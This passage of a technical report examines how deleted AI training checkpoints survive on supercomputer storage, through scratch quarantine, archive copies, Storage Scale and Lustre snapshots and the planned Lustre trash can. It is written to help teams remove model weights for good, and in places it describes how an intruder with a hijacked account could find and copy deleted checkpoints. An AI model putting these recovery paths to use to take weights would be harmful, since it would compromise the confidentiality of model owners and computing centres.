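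A purged checkpoint may still be recoverable. COECMS's *NCI scratch file management policy*, a guide for climate researchers, describes a two-stage process at NCI, Australia's national computing facility. After 100 days without access, NCI moves a file to a quarantine area where nobody can open it directly. For the next 14 days, the owner can restore it with a single command. Another command lists everything in quarantine, and an intruder who has taken over the owner's account could presumably run both.

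Snapshots at Queen Mary University of London kept purged files for three more days, according to the university's *A guide to using Apocrita's scratch storage*. NeSI publishes no recovery period, but it asks users who are missing a file to get in touch quickly and promises to try to retrieve it. This suggests its staff can sometimes recover purged data, though NeSI doesn't explain how.

Even at a centre with none of these safeguards, a purge only unlinks files. As after any ordinary deletion, their contents stay on the drives until other data overwrites them. At NERSC in 2014, Robinhood found the files to purge and a separate program unlinked them, at up to 1,900 per second. Purdue's warning that purged files "are not recoverable" means that the centre has no backup to restore, not that the data has been erased from the drives.

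### How purging creates more copies

Because scratch has no backup, centres tell users to copy anything important elsewhere. OLCF asks users to move files to project or archive storage as soon as the files are no longer in use, and NERSC recommends its tape archive. Purdue advises users to keep the primary copy in long-term storage from the start and to have their job scripts copy important results there automatically. A training run that follows this advice produces a second copy of each important checkpoint before anyone considers deleting the first.

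Warnings probably have a similar effect. The Alliance gives two weeks' notice so that users can move their data, and NeSI suggests moving it to the project directory, its long-term store (Freezer) or the user's own institution. Someone with two weeks to sort through thousands of files may well copy all of them to be safe. Purdue has stopped sending warnings, and Ohio Supercomputer Center sends none because, according to its *Proposed OSC Policies for Public Comments*, it has found no good way to tell users about what can be millions of files. Users at these two centres have more reason to copy early.

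Copying a file involves reading it, which usually postpones the purge of the original. The Alliance notes this and asks users to delete the original themselves. Suppose a checkpoint is due for deletion on 15 July and its owner copies it to project storage on 14 July. The original gets a new access time, so it stays on scratch until 15 September. Until then there are two complete copies, and the one on project storage has no purge date.

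Oak Ridge's archive, Kronos, stores files on disk and automatically copies them to tape. A user who archives a checkpoint from Orion can end up with three copies: the original, which now has another 90 days before it can be purged, one on Kronos's disks and one on tape. OLCF doesn't purge Kronos, and each project can store 200 TB there by default, enough for about 200 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model.

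The archived copy may also be open to more people. OLCF recommends the Globus transfer service, which does not preserve permissions, so files arrive with read permission for all users. This makes little difference in a user's private archive directory, because by default nobody else can enter it. But in the area that a project shares with other projects, any user of the archive could read a checkpoint that had been private on Orion.

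A run like Apertus's, with 15,000 checkpoints, is much too large to archive in full, so the purge may well remove most of what the run writes. Users archive the files they consider worth keeping, such as the final weights and the best intermediate checkpoints. An intruder would want the same files, and scratch purges do not delete them from the archive.

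## Storage Scale snapshots and how a schedule keeps a file

A snapshot can hold a checkpoint that nobody meant to keep, unlike an archive, which holds only what somebody put there. Centres take snapshots on a fixed schedule so that users can recover files they delete by mistake, and the same snapshots preserve files that users delete on purpose.

### Copy-on-write, block by block

Copying every file for each snapshot would take far too long. NERSC's Community file system has 114 PB of hard disks and a speed of 150 GB per second, according to NERSC's *Data Storage and Sharing* (2023). At that speed, reading the full system once would take nearly nine days.

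File systems therefore use copy-on-write. They copy nothing when they take a snapshot, and save a block's old contents only when someone is about to change or delete it. Suppose a file has three blocks, A, B and C:

1. The file system takes a snapshot. It records that the snapshot exists and copies no data. Anyone who opens the file through the snapshot reads A, B and C from the live file.
2. A user changes B. The file system saves the old B in the snapshot, then writes the new one. The snapshot now has its own B and still relies on the live file for A and C.
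3. The user deletes the file. The file system transfers A and C to the snapshot and frees only the new B, which no snapshot contains.

The file has now gone from its directory, but the snapshot has the complete original.

*Deferred copy-on-write of a snapshot*, an IBM patent by Sawdon and Schmuck, describes how this works in more detail. Every file has an inode, a record of its owner, permissions, size and disk addresses. A new snapshot is an empty table with room for a copy of each inode. If a user changes only a file's permissions, the file system copies the old inode into the table but writes "ditto" in place of the disk addresses, meaning that the contents are still with the live file. If a user deletes a file that hasn't changed since the snapshot, the file system only has to copy the disk addresses into the table. A 980 GB checkpoint can pass into a snapshot this way while its contents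 stay where they were on the disks.

IBM staff have described Storage Scale in the same terms as the patent, which doesn't by itself prove how the product works. In the mailing-list thread *Compression question* (IBM, 2019), one of them explained, without being completely sure, that a read from a snapshot follows "ditto" pointers to the newer inode.

Overwriting a checkpoint with zeros before deleting it, a common precaution, does not remove it from a snapshot that already contains it. With copy-on-write, the file system saves the original contents before it writes the zeros, so the snapshot keeps the working model. The snapshot also keeps the old checkpoint when a user saves a new one under the same file name.

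When there are several snapshots, the file system saves old data only in the most recent one, and older snapshots refer to newer ones for any data they lack. Suppose a checkpoint is in the snapshots from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and its owner deletes it on Wednesday evening. Its blocks go to Wednesday's snapshot. If an administrator then deletes that snapshot, the file system passes the blocks to Tuesday's, which still includes the checkpoint. The file system frees the blocks only when all three snapshots are gone.

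A snapshot starts out almost empty and grows as users change and delete files. Kaplan (2019) explained in *Querying size of snapshots* that Storage Scale doesn't seem to keep a simple count of the saved blocks. To find a snapshot's size, it has to go through the file system's metadata, which can take hours on a large, busy system. Administrators therefore can't quickly see how much disk space deleted checkpoints take up.

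### Global snapshots, fileset snapshots and the hidden directory

Storage Scale can take a snapshot of an entire file system, which IBM calls a global snapshot. It can also take a snapshot of a fileset, a directory tree that administrators manage as a unit. According to IBM's *Fileset-level snapshots*, only an "independent" fileset, one with its own set of inodes, can have its own snapshots. These snapshots also cover any other filesets that share that set of inodes.

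According to IBM's *mmcrsnapshot command*, only root, the administrator account with full control of the system, can create a global snapshot, but the owner of an independent fileset can create snapshots of that fileset. The same rules apply to deleting snapshots. A project leader who owns an independent fileset could therefore delete all its snapshots, but a checkpoint could remain in a global snapshot that only an administrator can delete.

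Deleting a whole fileset also leaves its contents readable in every global snapshot that includes it, according to IBM's *Filesets and global snapshots*. The fileset becomes empty and takes on the status "deleted", and it disappears completely only when the last of those snapshots is deleted. Administrators can list deleted filesets and see the latest snapshot that contains each one, so a centre that removes a finished project's fileset can check whether copies remain.

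Users reach snapshots through a directory, called `.snapshots` by default, that is normally at the top of the file system or fileset. According to IBM's *mmsnapdir command*, administrators can also make it available in every directory, hidden from listings as its counterpart at Oak Ridge is. The command `ls userA/.snapshots` then shows the snapshots that contain earlier versions of the directory `userA`. Administrators can rename `.snapshots`, and any user can look up its current name.

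### Why nobody can remove one file from a snapshot

Once a checkpoint is in a snapshot, its owner can't delete it there. Storage Scale allows changes to files and their attributes only in the live file system, and the deletion command described in IBM's *mmdelsnapshot command* takes the names of snapshots, not files. To remove one checkpoint early, an administrator has to delete every snapshot that contains it. If those are global snapshots, all other users also lose the earlier versions of their files stored there. A centre might do that after a serious leak, but probably not because someone forgot to exclude a checkpoint.

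This is a choice in the product's design. Sawdon and Schmuck also describe snapshots that users can modify, in which the file system first copies any data that an older snapshot still needs. IBM's "writable snapshot" is a separate cache that fetches files from an ordinary snapshot when someone opens them. Opening a checkpoint through the cache therefore creates another copy. Haustein and Puvvada (2024), in *Introducing the concept of “writable snapshots” with IBM Storage Scale*, explain that deleting a file there removes it only from the cache.

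IBM also sells "safeguarded copies", immutable snapshots intended to secure data against deliberate or accidental compromise (IBM, 2023). They share disk space with the live files, and users can read them online alongside ordinary snapshots. They are useful against an attacker who wants to destroy data, but they do not prevent the theft of a deleted model and may make it harder to remove early.

Storage Scale's own tools can't recover a snapshot after an administrator deletes it. Storage Scale forcibly closes any files that are open in the snapshot, so a program left running can't preserve a checkpoint by holding it open, as it can after an ordinary unlink. If a node fails during the deletion, the snapshot may remain in a state called `DeleteRequired`. Nobody can open it, but some of its data is presumably still on the disks until a later deletion command finishes removing it.

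### Old permissions stay in the snapshot

Suppose a user saves a checkpoint on Monday with read permission for everyone, the file system takes a snapshot that night, and the user restricts the file to its owner on Tuesday. The live file is now private, but the copy in the snapshot almost certainly still has Monday's permissions.

IBM's manual pages for snapshots don't discuss this case directly, but they say that a file's attributes can't be changed in a snapshot, and permissions are attributes. Sawdon and Schmuck explain that when a user changes permissions with `chmod`, the file system copies the old attributes into the snapshot before it applies the new ones. *IBM Spectrum Scale (GPFS) Snapshots*, a guide for users of the Trixie cluster in Canada, confirms that snapshots preserve permissions and that users can recover any data they had access to in the original location.

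Anyone who could read the checkpoint on Monday can therefore keep reading it in the snapshot until the snapshot expires. Tightening the permissions protects only the live file and later snapshots.

Restricting permissions on the file's directory may not stop other users from reading the snapshot copy. In one of IBM's examples, two paths lead to the same copy. One goes through the user's live directory, so that directory's current permissions should block access. The other starts from `.snapshots` at the top of the file system and goes only through saved directories, which keep their old permissions. In the sample listing from Trixie, every user can open the top-level `.snapshots` directory.

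Removing someone from a project's Unix group, however, should end their access to snapshot copies of a checkpoint that only the group could read. A file's attributes record which group may read it, not who belongs to the group, so the removal affects live files and snapshots alike. It makes no difference if everyone could read the checkpoint.

ZFS has the same problem. In the FreeBSD bug report *zfs/snapshot directory is always readable (also by non-privileged users)*, jbe (2022) pointed out that the only remedy for a wrong permission in a snapshot was to destroy all the snapshots.

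### NERSC: seven days, but not on scratch

NERSC has separate centrewide file systems for home directories, shared software (Common) and project data (Community). According to its data policy, all three are based on Storage Scale.

| File system | Software | Snapshots | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Storage Scale | Seven days | Source code and scripts |
| Common | Storage Scale | NERSC's guides disagree | Installed software |
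| Community | Storage Scale | Seven days | Data shared within a project |
| Perlmutter scratch | Lustre | None | Checkpoints and other temporary files |

NERSC's *Backups* lists Common among the file systems with a seven-day history, but NERSC's *File Systems overview* lists it as having no snapshots. The disagreement hardly matters here because few people would put a checkpoint on Common.

If a training run follows NERSC's advice and saves its checkpoints on scratch, they don't appear in snapshots. They get into snapshots when someone moves them to Community, for example to share a model with colleagues or to keep it from being purged. If a user puts a checkpoint there on Monday and deletes it on Friday, it remains available in snapshots for about another week.

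Every directory in Community contains a `.snapshots` entry, according to NERSC's *Community File System (CFS)*. The `find` command skips this hidden entry, so a user who searches a project directory for every copy of a model will miss those in snapshots.

NERSC makes the snapshots available on Perlmutter's login nodes and on its data transfer nodes, which move large files in and out of the centre, but not on compute nodes. A running job therefore can't load a deleted checkpoint directly. This does little to stop an intruder, who would probably arrive through a login node and could copy the files from there. All members of a project can access its Community directory by default, so an intruder who takes over any member's account can usually read the project's deleted checkpoints too.

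The live files on Community can last much longer than the snapshots. If a project isn't renewed, NERSC leaves its directory in place for a year, then archives and removes it over the next 90 days. The directory becomes read-only after the first 30 of those days, so for up to two months a team can still copy an old checkpoint but can't delete it. Users lose access when the 90 days end.

NERSC's next supercomputer, Doudna, will have a scratch file system based on Storage Scale, according to Berkeley Lab. The software will be able to take snapshots of scratch, but NERSC may or may not use that feature. Some centres do take snapshots of scratch. Queen Mary University of London, for example, used them to keep purged files for three days.

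### How to work out when the last copy ends

A file is in every snapshot that the file system takes between the file's creation and its deletion. The centre keeps each snapshot for a set period, and a copy of the file survives until all of those snapshots have expired.

Many centres keep a few snapshots for much longer than the rest, and a deleted file in one of them survives until that snapshot is deleted. The snapshot that keeps a file longest is therefore often older than the last one taken before the deletion.

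Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a schedule with three levels, which it sets out in INL's *Data Retention and Backup Policy*:

- Hourly snapshots between 06:00 and 19:00 every day, kept for eight days.
- Weekly snapshots every Friday at 21:00, kept for 31 days.
- Monthly snapshots on the last Friday of the month at 22:00, kept for 17 weeks.

If a user writes a checkpoint on Thursday 1 October 2026 and deletes it at noon on Monday 2 November, it remains available in snapshots for 116 days after the deletion. The last hourly snapshots to contain it expire on 10 November. The last weekly one, taken on the evening of Friday 30 October, expires on 30 November. The monthly snapshot taken that same evening lasts 119 days, until 26 February 2027.

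Other schedules give very different results for the same file. Trixie, which runs Storage Scale, keeps daily snapshots for seven days and one snapshot from each of the last three months. Its sample listing suggests that the monthly snapshots are taken on the first of the month.

| Centre | Snapshot that keeps the file longest | Approximate expiry | Time after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC (Community) | Last one before the deletion | 9 November 2026 | 7 days |
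| Trixie | 1 November | 1 February 2027 | 91 days |
| INL | 30 October | 26 February 2027 | 116 days |

A small change in timing can greatly affect how long a deleted checkpoint survives. If the user in Idaho had deleted the checkpoint at 21:30 on 30 October, it would have been in that evening's weekly snapshot but not the monthly one, and the last copy would have expired on 30 November. Waiting another hour would have kept it for 88 more days. A checkpoint that the user wrote on 31 October and deleted on 2 November would have been only in hourly snapshots and gone by 10 November.

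Luck matters less for a file that stays on disk for months. INL takes monthly snapshots four or five weeks apart and keeps each one for 17 weeks, so the most recent snapshot always has at least 12 weeks left. If a file is in that snapshot, a copy lasts for 12 to 17 weeks after the file is deleted.

INL's policy doesn't specify which directories have snapshots. It describes home, project and scratch directories, then gives one schedule for "HPC data storage systems". It doesn't name the file system either. If the schedule covers scratch, a checkpoint purged after 90 days would already be in at least two monthly snapshots, and a copy would remain for at least 12 weeks after the purge. The schedule also applies to "offsite backups", so there may be a second set of copies.

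Unlike reading a file on scratch, reading one in a snapshot doesn't postpone its removal. The expiry dates hold only if the centre's schedule runs properly. IBM's manual gives `mmdelsnapshot` as the only way to delete a Storage Scale snapshot, so a person or a scheduled program has to run it. If an administrator takes an extra snapshot before an upgrade and forgets about it, that snapshot can keep every file then on the system indefinitely.

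Administrators can also set retention by number of snapshots instead of age. IBM's *Storage Scale* (2023), a customer's feature request, quotes instructions for the graphical interface that tell the administrator to enter how many snapshots to keep in a given period. If the system deletes an old snapshot only when it takes a new one, a fault that stops new snapshots would also stop the old ones from being deleted.

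### What a daily snapshot catches when a run keeps its last three checkpoints

Many training runs automatically delete old checkpoints and keep only the last few. A daily snapshot preserves the checkpoints on disk when it is taken, but misses any that the software wrote and deleted since the previous snapshot.

Suppose a run saves every four hours and keeps the last three checkpoints, so each one is deleted 12 hours after it was saved. The centre takes a snapshot at 03:00 every day and keeps it for seven days:

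| Saved | Deleted | In Tuesday's 03:00 snapshot? | Last copy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 04:00 | Monday 16:00 | No | Monday 16:00 |
| Monday 08:00 | Monday 20:00 | No | Monday 20:00 |
| Monday 12:00 | Tuesday 00:00 | No | Tuesday 00:00 |
| Monday 16:00 | Tuesday 04:00 | Yes | The following Tuesday, 03:00 |
| Monday 20:00 | Tuesday 08:00 | Yes | The following Tuesday, 03:00 |
| Tuesday 00:00 | Tuesday 12:00 | Yes | The following Tuesday, 03:00 |

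The snapshot includes three of the six checkpoints. For the other three, the last column shows when they are removed from the file system, not when their data is overwritten.

If a run keeps *k* checkpoints and saves one every *s* hours, each stays on disk for *ks* hours. A daily snapshot captures a fraction *ks*/24 of them, or all of them if *ks* is at least 24. For a run that keeps three, this means daily snapshots capture every checkpoint if the saves are at least eight hours apart. If that run saved every 24 minutes, the interval used for Apertus, each checkpoint would last 72 minutes, and a daily snapshot would capture three of the 60 saved each day.

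Each daily snapshot misses 57 checkpoints, but this gives little protection because the three it captures are complete and nearly as good as any others from that day. After a week, the seven snapshots contain 21 checkpoints. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 980 GB per checkpoint, that is about 20.6 TB, although the user sees only three checkpoints, or 2.9 TB, in the directory. A snapshot taken during a save may also contain a partly written checkpoint.

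More frequent snapshots catch far more checkpoints. Under INL's schedule, daytime snapshots are 60 minutes apart and each checkpoint lasts 72 minutes, so every checkpoint on disk between 06:00 and 19:00 would be in at least one snapshot. That is about 35 of the day's 60 checkpoints. Eight days of hourly snapshots would hold about 280 checkpoints, or nearly 280 TB at the same size. The user would have set up the rotation to save space, and the snapshots would use most of the space saved. This is a good practical reason to leave scratch out of a snapshot schedule, as NERSC does, though NERSC doesn't give its reason.

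The few checkpoints on disk when the monthly snapshot is taken, late on the last Friday of the month, would last longest. A three-month training run would leave three checkpoints in each monthly snapshot, nine in all. Those from the final month would remain for 17 weeks, even if the team deleted every file it could see on the day the run ended.

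## Lustre snapshots and the Lustre trash can

Orion and Perlmutter's scratch both run on Lustre, where snapshots work differently from those in Storage Scale. Lustre's developers are building a trash can that would hold deleted files for several days. It would capture more checkpoints than a nightly snapshot does because it would collect files as users delete them.

### One snapshot on every target

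Lustre has no copy-on-write of its own and relies on the local file systems on its targets for it. Since version 2.10, released in 2017, administrators have been able to take a snapshot of a Lustre system if all its targets use ZFS. Lustre takes a ZFS snapshot of each metadata target and each storage target, and together these form a snapshot of the whole file system.

The targets are on many servers and don't all take their snapshots at the same instant. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Snapshots*, a set of design proposals, describes two ways this can go wrong. If the metadata target takes its snapshot first and a user then deletes a file, the storage targets may destroy the file's objects before they take their own snapshots. The finished snapshot contains the file's name, but opening the file gives an error. If the storage targets take their snapshots first and a user then creates a file before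 the metadata target takes its own, the finished snapshot contains the file's name but not its objects.

Lustre avoids both problems with a write barrier. While the targets take their snapshots, the metadata servers hold back every change to metadata, including new files, renames and deletions, so a user who runs `rm` has to wait. According to Lustre's operations manual, the barrier lifts after 30 seconds by default, even if nobody removes it.

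Administrators can also take a snapshot without the barrier. According to the proposals, simple scripts should be able to snapshot all the targets within 5 to 10 seconds of one another, so only files created or deleted in that window might be inconsistent. A checkpoint that has been on disk for an hour is complete in the snapshot with or without the barrier.

A checkpoint deleted just before the snapshot has lost its file names, but Lustre may still be destroying its objects in the background, which took hours in the 2022 case. In the proposals, the metadata server finishes any pending deletions before it raises the barrier. Otherwise, the storage targets' snapshots would keep objects that no longer have file names. Users couldn't open them, but someone with administrator access to the servers could still find pieces of the checkpoint.

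### Who can create, mount and destroy a Lustre snapshot

Only an administrator can create or destroy a Lustre snapshot. The command to create one, `lctl snapshot_create`, runs on the management server, which stores the file system's configuration. Lustre has no equivalent of the Storage Scale fileset owner, who can take and delete snapshots of one project's files.

Before users can read a new snapshot, an administrator must mount it on the servers, where it becomes a separate Lustre file system with its own name, and then mount that file system read-only on the nodes that should have access. The proposals give the example of `/scratch` and `/scratch-yesterday` side by side, with the second expected on only a limited number of nodes, typically login nodes. Anyone who could read a checkpoint when the snapshot was taken can presumably read it in the snapshot too, because the snapshot keeps the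 old permissions, as on Storage Scale.

The same proposals also describe a version in which snapshots would appear in a `.lustre/snapshot` directory on every node. A job on a compute node could then load a deleted checkpoint directly. The released feature uses separate mounts, so an intruder can reach a snapshot only from a node where an administrator has mounted it.

Administrators can also make backups from a snapshot, and a checkpoint may survive in a backup after the snapshot is deleted. They can take a snapshot before an upgrade and return the whole file system to it if the new software has serious bugs. Any checkpoint that was in the snapshot and that a user had since deleted would then reappear in its old directory.

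### Why deleting a checkpoint frees no space

When a user deletes a checkpoint that is in a snapshot, Lustre destroys the objects as usual, but the ZFS snapshot on each target still refers to the blocks, so ZFS doesn't free them. Deleting a 980 GB checkpoint frees almost no space until an administrator destroys the last snapshot that contains it.

A ZFS snapshot doesn't expire on its own, so a person or a scheduled script has to destroy it. Each snapshot covers all the files on its target, so, as on Storage Scale, an administrator can't remove one leaked checkpoint from it without destroying the whole snapshot.

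Snapshots have little effect on performance on ZFS, which already creates them internally every few seconds in normal operation. According to the proposals, keeping more of them is mainly a decision about how much space users can do without. On ldiskfs, the other local file system, snapshots would have to be made with LVM, Linux's volume manager, and each new one would slow down the live system considerably.

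This limits how many centres can use the feature. OpenSFS, the organization of Lustre's users and vendors, surveys them every year, and 47 replied in 2026. Of these, 64% use ldiskfs, 30% use ZFS and 6% use both (Jones, 2026, *Community Release Update*). At most about a third can therefore take snapshots with Lustre's built-in commands. Snapshots for ldiskfs were among the features that respondents most often missed.

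The survey figures don't show how many centres with ZFS take snapshots. Orion's targets use ZFS, so OLCF could take them, but that doesn't show that it does. The hourly and daily backups that OLCF describes are for home directories, and NERSC lists no snapshots for Perlmutter's scratch. Users can check whether a login node has a second, read-only copy of scratch mounted, but they can't easily detect a snapshot that an administrator took before an upgrade and never mounted.

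### When the trash can will arrive

The trash can doesn't depend on ZFS, so it could eventually affect many more centres. In April 2026 Jones listed it among the features planned for Lustre 2.18 and gave the fourth quarter of that year as the release's target date.

By August the schedule had slipped, and the trash can would probably miss version 2.18, which was still in development, according to OpenSFS's *LWG Minutes 2026-08-20* (2026). The developers hoped to finish the feature by the end of September. If it missed 2.18, the next opportunity would be version 2.19. The newest feature release was still 2.17, and Jones's announcement of that version did not list a trash can among its new features.

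Centres are also slow to upgrade. The most common version in the 2026 survey, by a clear margin, was 2.15, which first came out in June 2022. If centres take as long to adopt the trash can, many won't have it before the end of the decade. The details below come from the design and the developers' talks, and could still change.

### What happens to a deleted file

Qian and colleagues summarize the feature by saying that a deletion effectively becomes a rename. Suppose a user deletes `weights-01`, one file of a checkpoint in the directory `/scratch/run7/step-5000`. With the default settings, Lustre would handle it as follows:

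1. The metadata server checks whether the file has any other name. If it does, the server removes only this one and the trash can plays no part.
2. If this was the last name, the server looks for the user's trash directory, which is inside a hidden directory called `.lustre/trash`, and creates it if necessary. Only that user can open it.
3. Inside the user's trash directory, the server finds or creates a subdirectory that stands for `step-5000`. Its name is the 128-bit identifier of the original directory, so that files with the same name from different directories don't collide.
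4. The server moves `weights-01` into that subdirectory. It copies no data, and the storage targets keep the file's objects.
5. The server changes the file's owner, group and project to special trash identities.
6. It saves the original owner, group and project in an attribute of the file called `trusted.unrm`, together with the time of deletion. It also sets a flag that marks the file as deleted.

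To restore the file, Lustre reverses these steps. It changes the file's owner back to the one recorded in the attribute, deletes the attribute and moves the file to its old directory or another one that the user chooses. If a program has the file open when it is deleted, the file still goes into the trash can, but nobody can remove it permanently until the program closes it.

The trash can would keep the thousands of files from a large checkpoint together under their own names. `rm -r` deletes the files in a directory before the directory itself. When it deletes `step-5000`, Lustre renames the matching subdirectory in the trash can to `step-5000` and moves it into another subdirectory that stands for `run7`.

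The trash can applies to every way of deleting a file, including deletions from nodes with older Lustre software. Orion's purge agents use plain `rm`, so if OLCF turned the feature on and changed nothing else, a file purged after 90 days would then stay in the trash can for a time. A centre could avoid this by having the purge program empty the trash as well.

### Why the space seems to be free

Lustre counts a file's storage against its owner, group and project. Once these change to the trash identities, the file no longer counts towards the user's quota. If a user with 30 TB on scratch deletes ten checkpoints of 980 GB each, their quota usage falls to 20.2 TB, although the disks still hold all 30 TB.

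The developers would also change `df`, the standard command for showing free space, to count the space taken up by the trash as free. If a 100 PB file system held 60 PB of live files and 20 PB of deleted ones, the disks would be 80% full, but `df` would report 60%. An administrator can see the true figure with `lfs df --trash`.

According to the trash can's design page on the Lustre Wiki, this is because users would be confused if they deleted files and their usage didn't go down. But a gap between usage and visible files is also a useful warning, as it was in the 2022 case, and the trash can's default settings would hide it.

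Administrators can keep counting deleted files against their original owners' quotas. Qian and colleagues included this option because some users might otherwise get around their quotas by rotating files through the trash. It would also help a user who wants a checkpoint gone, since their quota usage would show that the data was still there. The setting applies separately to the owner, group and project, so a centre could leave deleted files out of the user's total but still count them in the project's.

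### When the trash can empties itself

The design triggers permanent deletion based on the age of the file and how full the storage is. The design page gives example limits of seven days for age, 80% full for a storage target with hard disks, and 90% full for one with flash. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) also gives seven days and 80% as examples. None of these figures is a default, and each centre would choose its own.

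On a busy system the space could run out well before the seven days do. If Lustre removes the oldest files first, a deleted file lasts for roughly

t = min(A, (fC − L) / d)

where A is the age limit, f is the fullness that triggers cleanup, C is the capacity, L is the amount of live data and d is the amount that users delete each day. For a 100 PB hard-disk system with the example values, this gives:

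| Deleted per day | Time in the trash with 60 PB of live files | Time in the trash with 75 PB of live files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 PB | 7 days | 5 days |
| 4 PB | 5 days | 30 hours |
| 10 PB | 2 days | 12 hours |

This treats the whole system as one pool, but each storage target fills up separately, so a file could be removed from the trash early because one of its targets was nearly full. One user's deletions can also push another user's files out of the trash. The design page gives the example of a group that deletes some files and can't restore them an hour later because a second group has written and deleted terabytes in the meantime.

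It is less certain how reliably the cleanup will run. According to the design page, it must not depend on a separate program that an administrator might forget to start. The metadata server already checks every five seconds how full the storage targets are, so it could delete the files itself. In September 2025, however, Qian and colleagues still listed cleanup under further development. They suggested that the server might handle only a basic or emergency version, perhaps deleting the oldest directory tree, and leave finer rules to an outside program. Dilger's slides from April 2026 also leave the complex rules to an outside program. If that program handled the age limit and stopped running, deleted checkpoints on a half-empty file system could stay for much longer than a week.

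For a training run that retains only its last few checkpoints, the trash can would keep far more of them than daily snapshots would. If the run saves a checkpoint every 24 minutes and retains three, a week of daily snapshots contains 21 checkpoints. The trash can could hold all 420 that the run deleted that week, which would take up about 412 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The designers have considered keeping short-lived files out of the trash, and suggest a minimum age of perhaps 65 minutes. Each of this run's checkpoints stays on disk for 72 minutes, so all of them would still go into the trash. If the run kept only two checkpoints at a time, each would last 48 minutes and be too young to go into the trash.

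### Who can read a file in the trash

The design page contradicts itself on whether users can read files in the trash. Its requirements say that neither users nor applications can read them, so that programs don't keep using deleted files, but a later passage says users can open them in read-only mode. Qian and colleagues also describe read-only access, and Dilger's more recent slides say that users can view and recover their own files until cleanup but cannot write to them. The owner will therefore almost certainly be able to read a deleted checkpoint.

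A ban on reading wouldn't have protected the checkpoint from an intruder who had taken over the owner's account, because the intruder could restore the file and read it in its original directory.

Finding deleted files would be easy too. When someone deletes files from a directory, it gets a virtual subdirectory called `.Trash`. Ordinary listings leave it out, but `ls run7/.Trash` shows what the user has deleted from `run7`, and standard tools can copy files from there. The low-level command `lfs trash list` also gives each file's size, original path and time of deletion, so an intruder could see which checkpoints a team had recently tried to delete.

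By default, the trash can keeps each user's deleted files in a directory that nobody else can open. If everyone could read a checkpoint, as they might in Orion's World Work area, deleting it would at least withdraw that access. An optional "plain" mode removes the separate user directories. Qian and colleagues give privacy as one reason for having those directories, so in plain mode a file that was open to everyone might well stay open after it is deleted.

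The design appears to sort deleted files by their owner, not by the person who deleted them. If a project leader deleted a former member's checkpoint while clearing out a shared directory, the checkpoint would go into the former member's trash, and that person could restore it if their account still worked.

Encrypted files stay encrypted in the trash. Lustre copies the directory's encryption settings along with them, so a reader still needs the key.

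### Which files bypass the trash can

The trash can responds to the removal of a file's last name. Several common ways of getting rid of data don't involve that, and users can also opt out:

| What the user does | What the trash can keeps |
|---|---|
| Deletes a file's last name | The whole file |
| Deletes one of several hard links | Nothing; the file remains under its other names |
| Renames a new file over an old one | The old file |
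| Truncates a file (cuts it to zero length) | Nothing |
| Overwrites a file's contents in place | Nothing |
| Deletes a file marked with the no-trash flag | Nothing |

If a training program always saves its latest checkpoint under one file name, the way it writes the file determines whether the old checkpoint goes into the trash. If the program writes the new data to a temporary file and then renames that over the old checkpoint, which is safer in case of a crash, the old checkpoint goes into the trash. If it instead opens the old file and writes over it, the trash can keeps no copy.

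With the renaming method, old versions could accumulate quickly. Lustre can add a timestamp to each name so that they can all stay in the same directory, or an administrator can set it to keep only the oldest or the newest version. The developers also want to limit the number of versions, but as of September 2025 they had not implemented this.

A user could get around the trash can by truncating a checkpoint to zero length before deleting it, which would leave only an empty file in the trash. This may not work for long, because the developers have proposed catching truncation too, by moving the old data objects to a new file in the trash can and giving the original file new ones. Overwriting a checkpoint with zeros before deleting it would also leave only zeros in the trash, but it would not remove the checkpoint from a snapshot that already contains it.

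The no-trash flag is more dependable. A user sets it on a file or directory with `chattr +d`, and flagged files skip the trash can when deleted. Qian and colleagues recommend it for temporary files and for sensitive files that nobody should be able to recover. The user has to set it before deleting the file, so it has no effect on a checkpoint already in the trash.

### How to remove a file permanently

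A file in the trash needs a second deletion. According to Qian and colleagues, ordinary `rm` works inside `.Trash`. A user who has deleted the directory `step-5000` would remove it for good with:

`rm -r run7/.Trash/step-5000`

They also describe `lfs trash clean --recursive DIR`, which permanently deletes everything in the trash from a directory and its subdirectories. Other forms of the command empty one user's trash or remove only files older than a given age. The design page uses different names for some of these commands, including `lfs trash delete` for single files and `lfs trash clear` for a directory. Users may need to check the manual for the version their centre installs.

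Where the trash keeps a deleted checkpoint depends on what the user deleted. If the user deleted the whole `run7` directory, `run7/.Trash` no longer exists, and the checkpoint is in the `.Trash` of the directory above. A team that has deleted checkpoints from many places would have to check the trash for each place, or empty the trash for every member.

After this second deletion, the owner has no command left to restore the file, and the design page describes it as unrecoverable. But its contents stay on the drives until something overwrites them, as they do after any other deletion.

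A snapshot may also contain a copy of the trash. Backup programs that go through the file system directory by directory won't see `.Trash`, but a backup of a whole metadata target includes it, according to the design page. A ZFS snapshot must include it too, because it covers everything on the target. If a centre uses the example limit of seven days for the trash and keeps each daily snapshot for seven days, a checkpoint deleted on 1 October would leave the trash on 8 October. The last snapshot containing it would expire on about 15 October, two weeks after the user deleted the checkpoint.

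### Recovery against confidentiality

The developers have a strong case for the feature. Scratch normally has no backup, so a mistyped `rm -rf` or a faulty script can destroy months of work. With a trash can, users could undo the mistake within minutes, without asking the centre's staff for help. They could also recover files created and deleted between two backups. The main drawback Qian and colleagues mention is that deleting large numbers of files may become slower.

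The developers also present the trash can as a defence against malicious deletion, but their argument for this is weaker. An intruder who controls the owner's account can run `rm` a second time inside `.Trash`, or set the no-trash flag first. The trash can would help against an attacker who didn't know about it or was in a hurry. A snapshot gives better protection because only an administrator can destroy it. The developers plan to record which job deleted a file, which would help staff trace the damage.

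Currently, on a Lustre system without snapshots, an intruder with an ordinary user account cannot read a checkpoint once its deletion has finished. With the trash can, the same intruder could copy a complete, working model for up to a week after its owner had deleted it. A week is much shorter than Orion's 90-day purge period, but that period applies to files that users have not deleted, while the trash can would also keep files they had decided to delete.

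Users would at least have more control over the trash can than they have over snapshots. They could permanently remove a single checkpoint without affecting anyone else's files, and could exclude a directory in advance. Setting the no-trash flag on the directory where a run rotates its checkpoints would be a reasonable compromise. The team is unlikely to want those files back, and on the 24-minute schedule, the flag would keep up to 412 TB out of the trash. The team could keep its code, logs and selected checkpoints in other directories, where the trash can would still protect them from accidental deletion.

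## Tape behind a file system: Canada's nearline storage and Oak Ridge's Kronos

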